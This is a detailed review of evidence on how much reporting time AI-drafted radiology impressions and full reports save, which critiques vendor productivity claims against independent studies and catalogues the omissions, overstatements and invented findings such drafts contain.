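| Assumptions | Dictating | Waiting, reading and editing | Composing time needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom model, 150 words a minute | 16 s | 20 s | 4 s |
| GPT-4.1 (11.6 s wait), 150 words a minute | 16 s | 30 s | 14 s |
| Custom model, 200 words a minute | 12 s | 20 s | 8 s |
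| Custom model, 120 words a minute | 20 s | 20 s | none |

The GPT-4.1 row is probably too favorable, because its drafts were 41 words longer than the custom model's and would take about ten seconds more to read at four words a second. However, the radiologist could use the wait to proofread the findings. If they sit idle instead, 11.6 seconds per report adds up to 19 minutes over 100 reports.

Composing time is the least certain number, and a draft can remove only part of it. The radiologist has to decide what the scan means and then find the words, and even with a draft still has to decide whether its words are right. The impression in the invented chest CT has 55 words, which take 22 seconds to dictate. A good draft would save that dictation and the time spent looking up the advice for a 9 mm nodule, but the radiologist would still have to decide whether the filling defect is a clot or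 an artefact. A short impression such as "No acute abnormality" takes about a second to say, which is less than the wait for the draft.

Rad AI says its product saves time partly because radiologists no longer have to review their findings or recheck the images before dictating the impression. Some of that rechecking gives them a second chance to notice mistakes, so skipping it is not always an improvement.

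### Editing times at UCSF

The 18.3-second figure comes from a chest CT reader study by Serapio and colleagues. Readers could edit each impression as they rated it, whether the fine-tuned model or the original radiologist had written it.

| Impressions | Model's draft | Radiologist's text |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.3 s | 12.2 s |
| Acute findings | 10.9 s | 11.6 s |
| Cancer staging | 22.2 s | 16.3 s |
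| Other (mainly nodules and interstitial lung disease) | 23.6 s | 9.2 s |
| Original impression up to 27 words | 21.7 s | 10.3 s |
| Original impression 28 to 45 words | 16.3 s | 14.9 s |
| Original impression 46 words or more | 16.6 s | 11.4 s |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = .13). The 95% intervals ran from 14.9 to 22.0 seconds for the drafts and from 8.5 to 16.5 for the radiologists' text, so the true gap could be close to zero or more than ten seconds. The test also compares ranks rather than averages, so a handful of drafts that needed long repairs may have raised the average without changing the ranks much.

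Neither column gives the time to write an impression from scratch, because nobody in the study dictated one. Readers in both groups corrected finished text, either a model's draft or a colleague's signed impression, and it would have been surprising if the drafts had been faster to correct. Unlike in daily work, the readers had no scans to look at and had not written the findings themselves. A radiologist who wrote the findings might check a draft faster, or might go back to the images and take longer. Serapio and colleagues say they couldn't measure the time saved because that would have required putting the model into the dictation software.

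Drafts took longest to edit when the original impression was short, although each length group contains only 13 or 14 drafts. An impression of 27 words takes at most 11 seconds to dictate, while editing the draft took nearly 22. For impressions of 46 words or more, dictation takes at least 18 seconds, about as long as a 1.9-second wait plus the edit, so any composing time the draft replaces is time saved. The readers changed 15 words per draft in the short group and 8 in the long group. The model tended to be wordy, and the readers were probably cutting material that the original radiologist had left out.

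The time readers spent on the radiologists' own impressions suggests a limit on how much time better models can save. Those impressions were already good enough to sign, and readers still spent 12 seconds on each. With the wait, a generated draft of the same quality would take about 14 seconds, compared with 16 seconds to dictate a 41-word impression. Radiologists could get much below 12 seconds only by reading less carefully.

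A study outside radiology supports the same conclusion. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the text in 24 AI-drafted reports on how patients were following their treatment. They rated the time saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale where 5 represented their usual practice, so they noticed no saving. The paper attributes this to clinical responsibility, which the physicians could not delegate to the software. The ratings reflect perceived rather than measured time, but they show that a low editing rate is poor evidence of a faster report.

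### Fewer words at Colorado Imaging Associates

The most detailed figures for impressions in daily use come from a case study that Rad AI published about a customer, a private practice with 48 radiologists. The company compared 21 of them before and after they began using its software, which the practice adopted in 2023. The study's headline result is an 80% reduction in dictated words per impression, from 67 to 15, but the time spent on each impression fell by only 30%.

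| Scans | Before | After | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 s | 21 s | 9 s |
| MRI | 50 s | 29 s | 21 s |
| CT | 52 s | 37 s | 15 s |

For ultrasound and X-rays, the case study gives only a 20% reduction. CT and MRI impressions took 50 seconds or more before the change, so if the average for all scans was 30 seconds, ultrasound and X-ray impressions must have averaged less than 30 seconds, and a 20% cut would save under 6 seconds.

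The formula predicts the gap between 80% and 30%. Before the software, the radiologists dictated 67 words in 30 seconds, or 2.2 words a second. At that pace, the remaining 15 words take 7 seconds, which leaves 14 of the 21 seconds with the software for waiting, reading and editing. The software therefore cut dictation by 23 seconds but added those 14. Rad AI puts the wait at 1 to 3 seconds, so reading and editing took 11 to 13 seconds, less than the 18.3 seconds that the readers at UCSF spent on each draft.

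That calculation assumes both averages cover the same reports, which is doubtful. The 67-word average is much longer than the 41 words on Moffitt's complicated cancer scans, even though the Colorado figures seem to include many short X-ray impressions. The case study explains neither this difference nor how the company timed an impression. If timing started when the radiologist moved to the impression field, the measured time would exclude any composing done while looking at the images.

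Comparing radiologists with their own earlier work is reasonable because it removes differences between fast and slow readers. But Rad AI had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of scans or an update to the dictation software could account for part of the drop. The company doesn't explain how it chose the 21 radiologists or what happened to the other 27. If it left out those who tried the software and gave up, the average saving for the whole practice would be smaller.

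### A faster step in a long report

Most of a radiologist's time goes into looking at images and describing them. If the impression takes up a share $f$ of reporting time and a draft cuts the impression step by a fraction $c$, then:

$$\text{reduction in reporting time} = f \times c$$

If the impression takes a fifth of the radiologist's time and automation cuts that step by 30%, the total saving is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. A fifth is probably too high for CT. If Colorado's 52-second CT impression were a fifth of the work, the radiologist would have to finish the whole scan in 4 minutes and 20 seconds, and measured reporting times are longer. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), radiologists took an average of 573 seconds to review a chest CT and complete the report from a standard template. *Time Is Money* (Sexauer and Bestler, 2022) used timestamps from a hospital in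 Basel and found an average dictation time of 15.8 minutes for a chest CT. The Colorado impression would be 9% of the first figure and 5% of the second, so saving 15 seconds would shorten reporting by 2.6% or 1.6%.

These comparisons combine different hospitals and different definitions of reporting time, and academic departments may be slower than private practices. Even so, the comparisons make some advertised savings hard to believe as typical results. Rad AI promises "60+ minutes per day" on one page. Saving an hour would take 400 reports a day at 9 seconds saved per report, or 240 CT scans at 15 seconds per scan. At the pace of the 573-second study, a radiologist would finish about 50 chest CTs in eight hours and save about 13 minutes. The company doesn't explain how it calculated its figure.

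On a newer page, Rad AI claims that its software cuts the time to create an impression by more than half and lets radiologists complete reports "up to 2× faster". Drafting the impression automatically can double the speed of a whole report only if the impression takes at least half of the reporting time. If it takes exactly half, the draft must eliminate that time entirely. A radiologist who writes only very short reports might spend nearly half of the time on impressions, but a draft probably wouldn't eliminate all of it.

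According to AuntMinnie's *Nuance launches new AI dictation tool*, users of Nuance's Smart Impression reported saving "up to a minute" per report while the tool was still in limited use. The average Colorado radiologist spent less than a minute on a CT or MRI impression. The claim may be true of a few very long reports, but users' best cases don't show the average saving. In a later product brief, Nuance again relies on users' accounts of significant daily time savings. Microsoft, its parent company, promises time savings on the current product page without giving a number.

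### Productivity claims and heavy users

LucidHealth, a multistate US radiology group, tested Rad AI's software with ten radiologists. According to Rad AI's *A Small Section on the Radiology Report With Outsized Impact*, CT turnaround improved by 6%, and the radiologists' productivity, measured in relative value units (RVUs), rose by 11%. US insurers use RVUs to price medical work, so an MRI counts for more than an X-ray.

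It isn't clear what the 6% measures. Turnaround time normally runs from the scan or the request to the signed report, and much of it is time in a queue, which depends on staffing and scan volume. In one place Rad AI calls the figure the turnaround for creating a CT report, which sounds more like reporting time, and in another just report turnaround. If it is reporting time, it fits the calculation above only when the impression takes up about a fifth of the work.

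The 11% gain is harder to explain by faster impressions alone. Producing 11% more in the same hours means spending about 10% less time on each unit of work. If drafts cut impression time by 30%, impressions would have to take up a third of the working day to account for that saving. Other things can raise RVUs per shift, such as a busier month, longer shifts or a larger proportion of CT and MRI. Rad AI's *Proving ROI in Radiology AI* adds that the group achieved the gain in less than a month, which leaves little time for such variations to even out. Neither account mentions a control group.

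The same page reports CT reductions of up to 40% for "some radiologists". The ten radiologists in the pilot averaged a 6% reduction. If one of them had reached 40%, the other nine would have averaged about 2%, and if two had, the other eight would on average have become slightly slower. This assumes that the radiologists with the largest reductions were in the pilot and that each radiologist counts equally in the average. In a testimonial on Rad AI's product page, a radiologist at the practice where LucidHealth first deployed the product puts the boost to efficiency on CT, MRI and PET at 25 to 30%. That could be accurate for one person, but it is several times the pilot group's measured gain on CT.

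The weakest comparison comes from a large health system in the western United States that began using the software in June 2024. Rad AI reports that early "power users" created MRI impressions 62% faster and CT impressions 55% faster than non-users, but the radiologists chose whether to use the tool. Suppose one radiologist has always taken 25 seconds per impression and another 50. If the first adopts the tool and it has no effect, the user will still appear 50% faster than the non-user. Quick, technically confident radiologists may well be the ones who adopt new software early, and those whose scans suit the drafts are more likely to keep using it. In Colorado, where the company compared radiologists with their own past performance, the reductions were 40% for MRI and 30% for CT. This selection effect may explain part of the difference between the two sets of figures, although the hospitals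 and software versions also differed.

The time a department saves also depends on how often its radiologists use the drafts. The top adopters at LucidHealth used them in more than 80% of their reports. A radiologist who uses them in 40% would get about half the benefit, or less if unwanted drafts are slow to dismiss.

### Independent timings

Few researchers without a product to sell have measured the time saved or lost. In April 2026, Phadke and colleagues still listed the effect of automatic impressions on reporting efficiency in routine practice, and how radiologists edit the drafts, as subjects for future work.

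The closest independent study is *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Reporting*, which followed one abdominal radiologist at Mayo Clinic in Arizona. The radiologist used a custom version of ChatGPT with templates for particular diseases, so the study covers more than the impression. The researchers compared 609 scans from early 2024 and the winter of 2025–26, measuring the time between one scan and the next.

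| Scan | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT with contrast | 23.0 min | 13.0 min | 0.0021 |
| CT without contrast | 18.5 min | 7.0 min | 0.0017 |
| MRI with contrast | 14.0 min | 16.0 min | 0.2808 |
| MRI without contrast | 14.0 min | 7.0 min | 0.0889 |

Ten minutes is far more than anyone spends on an impression, so faster impressions can't explain the result for CT. Something else must have changed over the nearly two years, perhaps the templates, the way the radiologist worked, the mix of scans or the number of interruptions. Neither MRI result was statistically significant. With contrast, the interval was slightly longer afterward. Without contrast, it halved, but the study had only 114 MRI scans in total, too few to separate that from chance. The pattern is the opposite of Colorado's, where MRI gained the most. The researchers suggest that templates suit standardised CT examinations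 better than varied MRI ones, whereas a tool that only drafts the impression should help most where impressions are long.

Total reporting time is also a poor measure for detecting an effect this small. Timestamps include phone calls and conversations, and Sexauer and Bestler had to model their data to limit the influence of such outliers. If reporting times have a standard deviation of five minutes, a study would need about 6,300 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-second saving. A small trial that finds no change in total reporting time therefore doesn't show that drafts are useless, and a change of several minutes probably comes from something other than the impression.

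### Mental effort and fatigue

Radiologists may value drafts even when the drafts save little time. Rad AI argues that writing an impression is among the most demanding parts of reporting, because the radiologist has to recall, rank and restate all the findings, dozens of times per shift. Kevin Woolley, a radiologist at Colorado Imaging Associates, says in a Rad AI case study that much of the stress comes from putting thoughts into spoken words, and he estimates that the software does about 99% of that work. He also says he can now do 5 to 10% more work and feels less tired at the end of the day.

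A drafted impression could plausibly make reporting less tiring, since reading 40 words takes less effort than composing them and talking for hours strains the voice. Drafts may also help after an interruption, because the radiologist returns to a list of the main findings rather than a blank field. But checking is also tiring, especially when a draft has six points and the radiologist had three in mind. According to Rad AI, radiologists go back and change the findings in about 5% of reports while reviewing the draft. Those changes may be worth the time, but they are extra work.

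The evidence for less fatigue consists almost entirely of testimonials, and companies choose which ones to publish. In Nuance's December 2023 announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News, early adopters cited lower workload-related stress but gave no measurements. People who try a product early tend to be enthusiastic, and those who stop using it rarely appear in the publicity. After 10 hours of training over five days, the radiologist at Mayo Clinic in Arizona reported a better work-life balance for CT and was neutral about the complex MRI templates, but this is one person's opinion of a broader tool. Phadke and colleagues did not measure mental workload, and neither the Colorado nor the LucidHealth account includes a fatigue or workload scale.

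How radiologists use the saved time matters as much as how much they save. LucidHealth's result is a rise in work done per shift, and Woolley also describes doing more. Radiologists who use the saved seconds to read extra scans interpret more images each day, and a draft impression doesn't reduce the work of interpreting them.

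## How much time do prefilled and AI-drafted reports save?

Some software fills in the findings as well as the impression, and hospitals have timed it more carefully than anyone has timed tools that write only the impression. Average savings range from about six seconds per chest X-ray to almost six minutes per CT scan, though some radiologists got slower.

### Bone-density reports

A DEXA scan measures bone density with low-dose X-rays, and its report is mostly numbers. For several parts of the skeleton, the radiologist copies the density and two scores that compare it with reference populations, then assigns a diagnostic category and notes any change since the last scan. Paras Lakhani and colleagues at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia built software that reads the numbers off the scanner's images and uses fixed rules to draft a complete report.

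AuntMinnie's *AI system cuts DEXA turnaround time, improves reports* describes a 2026 study that compared reports from before and after two academic and two community sites adopted the software. The study measured report creation time from the start of the report to the first signature, and turnaround time from the end of the scan to the final signature. The figures are medians.

| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
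|---|---|---|---|
| Creation time, academic sites | 3.48 min | 0.87 min | 75% |
| Creation time, community sites | 1.42 min | 0.63 min | 56% |
| Turnaround, academic sites | 2.40 h | 0.96 h | 60% |
| Turnaround, community sites | 133.82 h | 42.10 h | 69% |

(The article's opening summary gives reductions of up to 60% for creation time and up to 75% for turnaround, but its own figures give 75% and 69%.)

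The saving in creation time is believable because the software takes over copying, which needs little judgment. The study had no comparison site without the software, so other changes could account for part of the drop, though they are unlikely to explain a 75% drop on their own. At the academic sites, the first signature may sometimes be a trainee's, in which case the measured time excludes the senior doctor's check.

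The team also checked 100 reports per site against the scanner images. At the community sites, only 45% of the original reports were complete, while all of the drafts were. Radiologists there had probably been quick partly because they left things out, so the drafts would save more than 47 seconds compared with writing equally complete reports.

### Knee MRI reports in Switzerland

Prefilling the report saved much less time for knee MRI than for bone density, which takes less judgment. Benoit Rizk and colleagues studied 1,285 knee examinations at ten private centres, read by four musculoskeletal specialists and four general radiologists. Richard Dargan's article in the RSNA 2025 Daily Bulletin describes three ways of working: reporting without AI, reporting with the AI results displayed beside the images, and reporting in a structured template where the software had already filled in the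 description and impression. The commercial software assesses the knee's cartilage, menisci and ligaments, according to Yee's *AI-assisted reporting for knee MRI enhances workflow efficiency*.

With the prefilled template, reporting time fell by 13.4% overall and by 17.5% for the general radiologists. The specialists saved less time, which Rizk attributes to their already efficient routines. Displaying the results beside the images saved no time and sometimes slowed reporting slightly. Dargan doesn't define reporting time or give it in minutes, but 13.4% of a ten-minute report would be about 80 seconds.

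AuntMinnie's *Good news, bad news about AI for knee MRI reports* explains that the team measured the three methods one after another between September 2023 and October 2024. The prefilled template came last, when the radiologists had months of practice with the software. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the faster reporting with the template, because it should also have helped somewhat in the middle phase, when nobody got faster. The simpler explanation is that results in a separate window give the radiologist something extra to read and still leave the whole report to dictate.

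### The template's share of the saving

Prefilled text often comes with a structured template, and the template may save more time than the AI. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) separates their effects. Eight readers at University Hospital Aachen, including medical students, reported bedside chest X-rays in three ways, with 35 X-rays per session.

| Reporting method | Average time per X-ray |
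|---|---|
| Free text | 88 s |
| Structured template | 37 s |
| Structured template prefilled by AI | 25 s |

Of the 63 seconds saved, 51 came from the template and only 12 from the AI suggestions. In a study that compared AI drafts only with free text, all 63 would appear to come from the AI. The readers also looked around the image less, averaging 205 rapid eye movements over the X-ray in free-text reporting and 97 with the prefilled template. Some of the time was therefore saved by spending less time looking at the X-ray, which may not be a good thing.

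### Whole drafts of X-ray reports at Northwestern

The largest detailed study of reports drafted from images comes from Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system around Chicago that built its own model. The model receives the X-ray, an earlier X-ray for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. Within seconds, it drafts a whole report, which the radiologist can open as a template in the usual dictation software.

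Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote with AI drafts against 11,980 that the same radiologists wrote just before they first used the model. They matched the numbers of chest and other X-rays and excluded reports involving a trainee. Average documentation time, logged by the reporting software, fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds or 15.5%. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be between about 8 and 51 seconds.

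Unlike Rad AI's Colorado case study, the study by Huang and colleagues had a control group. They matched each user with a radiologist in the same section who didn't use the model. The control radiologists' times did not change over the period, so a general speed-up across the department is an unlikely explanation.

However, the study was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each case whether to open the draft. If they skipped it for complicated films, the reports written with drafts would be for easier cases than the earlier reports, and comparison with the control group would not show this. The two sets had similar proportions of each body part, but a normal knee is easier to report than a badly broken one.

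Working faster didn't seem to make reports less accurate. Radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and rated the two groups about equally. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports with drafts and 16 of those without. The reviewers all gave the same accuracy score for only 61% of the reports, so they could have missed a small decline.

The paper puts the total saving at over 63 hours. But 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 reports is 98 hours, which fits the paper's other estimate, a drop from about 79 radiologist shifts to 67. Northwestern University's publicity article *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025) gives an inflated impression by leading with a productivity gain of "up to 40%". Only some radiologists reached 40%, and the average was 15.5%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Northwestern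 Medicine Develops Own Generative AI Tool for Radiology*. The same article mentions unpublished gains of up to 80%.

### CT drafts

Northwestern later extended the system to CT and presented results on 52,230 scans, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest, at the radiology society's 2025 meeting. The drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, or nearly a quarter of the reporting time, according to *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025). This implies that a report had taken about 24 minutes. The study again compared these reports with the same radiologists' reports from just before, but Carey mentions no control group of non-users this time.

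Other CT studies found similar percentage savings but fewer minutes saved. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, simulated drafts cut the time for a chest CT from 573 to 435 seconds, also about a quarter. In a retrospective study described in Hall (2026), *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, software that assesses lung nodules cut median chest CT reporting time by more than three minutes, or nearly 15%. Baseline reporting times range from under 10 minutes to about 24, probably because timestamps from daily work include interruptions and reading tests have few, so percentages are safer to compare than minutes.

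### Suggestions while the radiologist types

Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested a tool that works more like text prediction on a phone. As the radiologist types, a model that takes the X-ray as input suggests the next words in grey, and the radiologist presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing. The tool shows a suggestion only when the model assigns it a probability above 0.5.

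Three radiologists in Munich reported the same 50 chest X-rays with and without the tool, in random order. Writing time ran from the first keystroke to the last, so it excludes time spent looking at the image before typing.

| Radiologist | Suggestions accepted | Without tool | With tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (8 years' experience) | 68% | 72 s | 52 s | 27% faster |
| 2 (4 years) | 66% | 143 s | 127 s | 11% faster |
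| 3 (3 years) | 41% | 134 s | 147 s | 9% slower |
| All | 59% | 114 s | 105 s | 7.8% faster |

Only the first radiologist's change was statistically significant. The overall gain had a p-value of .08, so the study doesn't establish that the tool saves time on average. The baseline also favored the tool, because the radiologists typed free text without templates or stored phrases, which few departments do. The Aachen results suggest that a template would have removed much of the typing.

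Pellegrini and colleagues report a larger gain for longer, more complex reports. They split each radiologist's reports by how long they had taken without the tool. The tool cut writing time by 18.3% in the slow group and added 12.7% in the quick group, though the increase wasn't significant. The split alone could produce much of this pattern. A report that took unusually long the first time because the radiologist hesitated would tend to be quicker on a second attempt, with or without the tool, and an unusually quick report would tend to be slower. When the researchers grouped the X-rays by content instead, the time savings were largest for those with a single finding, at about 23%, so the benefit doesn't appear to grow with complexity.

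Testimonials can mislead about time savings. In the questionnaire, the third radiologist rated the tool's improvement to writing speed at 4 out of 5, despite taking 9% longer with it.

### A review of 101 studies

These results are too different to average. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) tried to pool the research in their systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, but could not. They included 101 studies, 11 of which drafted impressions or conclusions from findings or reports. None had a low risk of bias. Eleven studies contributed evidence on reporting time or editing, but no two measured the same outcome in a comparable way, and they rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

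The review's rating covers 21 studies, which don't include Northwestern's X-ray study. The review also excluded conference abstracts, so it omits the Swiss knee results and Northwestern's CT results, and its search ended in May 2026, before the bone-density study appeared. The evidence is somewhat better than the rating implies, mainly because of Northwestern's control group.

The review illustrates its mixed results with two studies. In one, AI help cut the reading time for brain MRI from 61 to 53 seconds. A minute is too short to read a brain MRI, and these readers appear to be the six radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues, who worked from written findings without images. If so, AI saved them eight seconds on diagnosing from text, which is close to what an impression tool does.

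The other study is the UCSF test of draft impressions. According to the review's abstract, drafting increased editing time. This could mislead because the study compared editing a draft with editing a colleague's finished impression, not with dictating one.

### Why some radiologists gain and others don't

The time a draft saves depends first on how much of it the radiologist keeps. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore who reported chest X-rays with a tool that proposes each finding as a tag to accept or reject, then builds the report from the accepted tags. A normal report needs one click and each extra finding requires another decision, so the tool saved less time on X-rays with more findings. It cut the median time from opening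 the X-ray to finalising the text by 88% with no findings, 63% with one, 48% with two and 43% with three or more.

The share of suggestions that radiologists accept can't fully explain how much time they save. Radiologists 1 and 2 in Munich accepted almost the same share, yet one saved 27% and the other 11%. The number of changed words doesn't predict the saving well either. At Northwestern, radiologists made about 31 word changes per 100 words in chest X-ray drafts and 63 in drafts for other body parts, but the time saved did not differ significantly between the two. Deciding that a sentence is wrong may take much longer than deleting it.

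Experience doesn't have a consistent effect either. General radiologists gained more than specialists on knee MRI, but in Singapore the chest and heart specialists cut their median time by 79%, while most other specialists cut theirs by 47%. Specialists may gain less from help with the diagnosis but may spot wrong suggestions faster.

Gains can also take time to appear. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that introduced lung-nodule software. It timed junior radiologists from loading the images to submitting the draft, and compared chest CT with scans of other body parts, which the software didn't cover. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, chest CT reports took 0.90 minutes longer in the first year relative to the comparison scans, though this wasn't statistically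 significant. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, they were 2.66 minutes faster by the second year.

The pooled increase of 0.86 minutes is a poor summary of the two hospitals. Changgung produced 79% of the chest reports before the software was introduced, and Anzhen produced 75% afterward, so the pooled figure probably reflects some differences between the hospitals. Changgung adopted the software later and has no second-year data, so it is unclear whether its radiologists would eventually have become faster too.

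### Reporting time and turnaround time

Turnaround time consists of reporting time and two waits:

$$\text{turnaround time} = \text{waiting to be read} + \text{reporting time} + \text{waiting for the final signature}$$

If an X-ray waits an hour before a radiologist opens it, Northwestern's saving of 29.4 seconds would shorten turnaround by less than 1%. Faster reporting also doesn't shorten the wait for an X-ray that arrives at night when nobody reads until morning.

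Faster reporting can still matter a great deal when radiologists can barely keep up. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reader and X-rays that arrive at random, the average turnaround is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of X-rays that arrive per hour and $\mu$ is the number the radiologist can report per hour. At 189.2 seconds each, $\mu$ is 19.0, and at 159.8 seconds it is 22.5.

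| X-rays arriving per hour | Turnaround without drafts | Turnaround with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.6 min | 3.6 min |
| 18 | 58 min | 13 min |

The same 29-second reduction saves one minute in a quiet department and 45 minutes in a busy one. Real departments have several readers, urgent cases and breaks, so the numbers are only illustrative. The gain disappears if managers respond to faster reporting by assigning more work, which pushes $\lambda$ back towards $\mu$.

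A shorter queue may explain some of the drop in turnaround for bone-density scans, but not all of it. At the community sites, turnaround fell by 92 hours, while each report took only 47 seconds less. Those seconds would add up to 92 hours of continuous work only if about 7,000 reports were ahead in the queue. More likely, radiologists stopped putting off a tedious task once a draft was ready, or the sites changed how they assigned the scans.

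The Singapore study has a similar gap between the time saved on reporting and the drop in turnaround. Median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, while mean turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82. The eight radiologists read an average of about 132 X-rays each. If each X-ray took a minute and a half less, a radiologist would finish the last report a little over three hours earlier and the average report a little over an hour and a half earlier, but mean turnaround fell by more than 13 hours.

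Part of the explanation is that the software also sorted the worklist. Sorting moves urgent X-rays ahead of others but can't by itself shorten the average wait much when the total work stays the same. The difference between the sessions probably matters more, because radiologists first reported the X-rays as they came in during routine work, then reported the same saved set with the software at least four weeks later. Sridharan and colleagues also counted turnaround from the start of the reporting session, so their figure doesn't measure how long patients or referring doctors waited.

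### What carries over to impression-only tools

The number of minutes saved at one site doesn't apply to another. Northwestern saved 5.7 minutes per CT, more than six times the 52 seconds that Colorado's radiologists spent on a CT impression before they had software.

Software can also save time without drafting the impression. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes a test in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts that contained findings but no impression. Average reading and reporting time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, a saving that an impression tool would not provide.

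The bone-density result also needs careful interpretation, even though it comes from fixed rules and structured data, because the software was fast as a result of filling in the fields itself. If the radiologist has to enter a thyroid nodule's size and type by hand, a rule that writes the impression from those entries saves only the time spent wording the last few lines.

Some radiologists in these studies were slower with full drafts, but that is weak evidence that impression tools slow people down. A radiologist has to compare every statement in a full draft with the images, but can check a draft impression mainly against the findings they have just dictated, which should be quicker. An impression tool may therefore save a larger share of the time spent on the step it replaces than a full draft does, even though that step is short.

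The lesson about placement probably does apply to impression tools. The Swiss radiologists saved time only when the software put its output into the report, so an impression that has to be copied from a separate window is likely to lose much of its benefit. The variation between readers probably applies too, so a study of impression tools needs many radiologists as well as many reports. The Northwestern study had almost 24,000 reports but only 12 radiologists for chest X-rays and 15 for other body parts, and its margin of error was larger than the ten or twenty seconds an impression tool might save.

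## What do automatic impressions leave out, overstate or get wrong?

The time a radiologist needs to check a draft impression depends on what can be wrong with it. Drafts can leave findings out, change how certain a finding is, add things the findings don't support, get details wrong, or hide the main point among minor ones. Researchers have counted omissions and invented content, though mostly in models that are now out of date, and have hardly counted changes in certainty.

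### Errors on the invented chest CT

The two most important findings on the invented scan are a small filling defect in the right lower lobe, which may be a motion artefact, and a new 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe. A draft could mishandle them in several ways.

| Error | Text of the draft | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Possible small embolus in the right lower lobe, or motion artefact." | The nodule is missing, so it may get no follow-up. |
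| Overstatement | "Acute pulmonary embolism in the right lower lobe." | The doubt is missing, so the patient may take blood thinners for months. |
| Understatement | "No pulmonary embolism." | A possible clot has become a clear negative. |
| Unsupported statement | "New 9 mm nodule, consistent with metastasis." | The findings mention no cancer elsewhere. |
| Wrong detail | "New 6 mm nodule in the right upper lobe." | The side is wrong, and the Fleischner advice for 6 mm is a CT after 6 to 12 months, not 3. |
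| Buried main point | Seven points, with the embolus fifth, after the gallstones and the normal heart. | Every statement may be true, but a hurried reader could miss the embolus. |

The categories of omission, overstatement and error overlap. A draft that drops "may be artefact" from the description of a possible embolus overstates how certain the finding is. Researchers also classify errors differently. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for scoring reports one finding at a time, has separate classes for errors of location, measurement, severity, certainty and comparison with earlier scans. Other studies count naming the wrong side of the body as invented content.

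Omissions take the most judgment to assess, because an impression may reasonably leave out some findings, such as gallstones, but not others, such as a nodule. Researchers who compare drafts with the radiologist's own impression treat that radiologist's choices as correct. Those who compare drafts with the findings have to decide for themselves what belonged in the impression. Omission rates from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

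### Missing findings

Zhang and colleagues checked 100 X-ray drafts from 2018 and found that 24 lacked critical information, while eight contained something inaccurate or unsupported. Six drafts were ungrammatical, four were repetitive, and 63 had none of these faults. In one report on the lower spine, the only abnormality was a slight backward slip of one vertebra on the next. The radiologist put it first in the impression, but the draft was "no acute bony or articular abnormality". This is arguably true, since the slip may be old, but it does not help a doctor trying to explain the patient's back pain.

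A model that imitates past impressions can omit important findings. Suppose that radiologists mentioned a certain finding in 40% of past impressions of similar scans. A model that picked its words at random according to their probabilities would mention the finding in about 40% of drafts. A model that always picks the most likely wording would leave it out, even for patients in whom it was important, unless something else in the findings made a mention more likely.

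Automatic impressions are probably least reliable for rare findings, because the model has seen few examples of them. *HalluCXR* (2026) studied a related task, in which models describe chest X-rays directly from the images, and found that they invented common abnormalities and missed uncommon ones. They most often fabricated lung opacity (29.6%), fluid around the lungs (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%), while they missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of collapsed lungs. According to the paper, this pattern is consistent with bias learned from the frequencies in the training data. But a small fracture is also harder to see than a large amount of fluid. A program that works from written findings doesn't have to interpret images, so its bias is probably weaker.

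There is little evidence on how well automatic impressions handle rare findings. The 2024 model by Serapio and colleagues scored lowest on a mixed group of chest CT reports (3.40 out of 4, against 3.86 for radiologists), but this is weak evidence that it struggles with unusual diagnoses. The nine drafts in the group covered five cases of interstitial lung disease and four of nodules, and nodules are among the most common findings on chest CT. The seven human impressions also included two lung transplants and an aneurysm, which none of the drafts covered.

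How much judgment a case requires may matter more than how rare it is. The worst-rated draft in that study named usual interstitial pneumonia instead of non-specific interstitial pneumonia. The two patterns differ in outlook and treatment, and radiologists also find them hard to tell apart from a written description.

Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) found much higher omission rates in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a Berlin study of reports on thrombectomy, in which a doctor removes a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. They fine-tuned the models on 1,900 German reports and had them summarise the findings of 100 others. Radiologists then checked the summaries by the four best models, all small models released in 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

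In 53 of the 100 reports, the findings contained additional information that belonged in the summary, such as a complication. Depending on the model, 33 to 40 of the 53 summaries left it out, and only 4 to 10 gave it completely and correctly. One patient had a bleed during the procedure that stopped by itself. All four models left it out and stated that there had been no complication.

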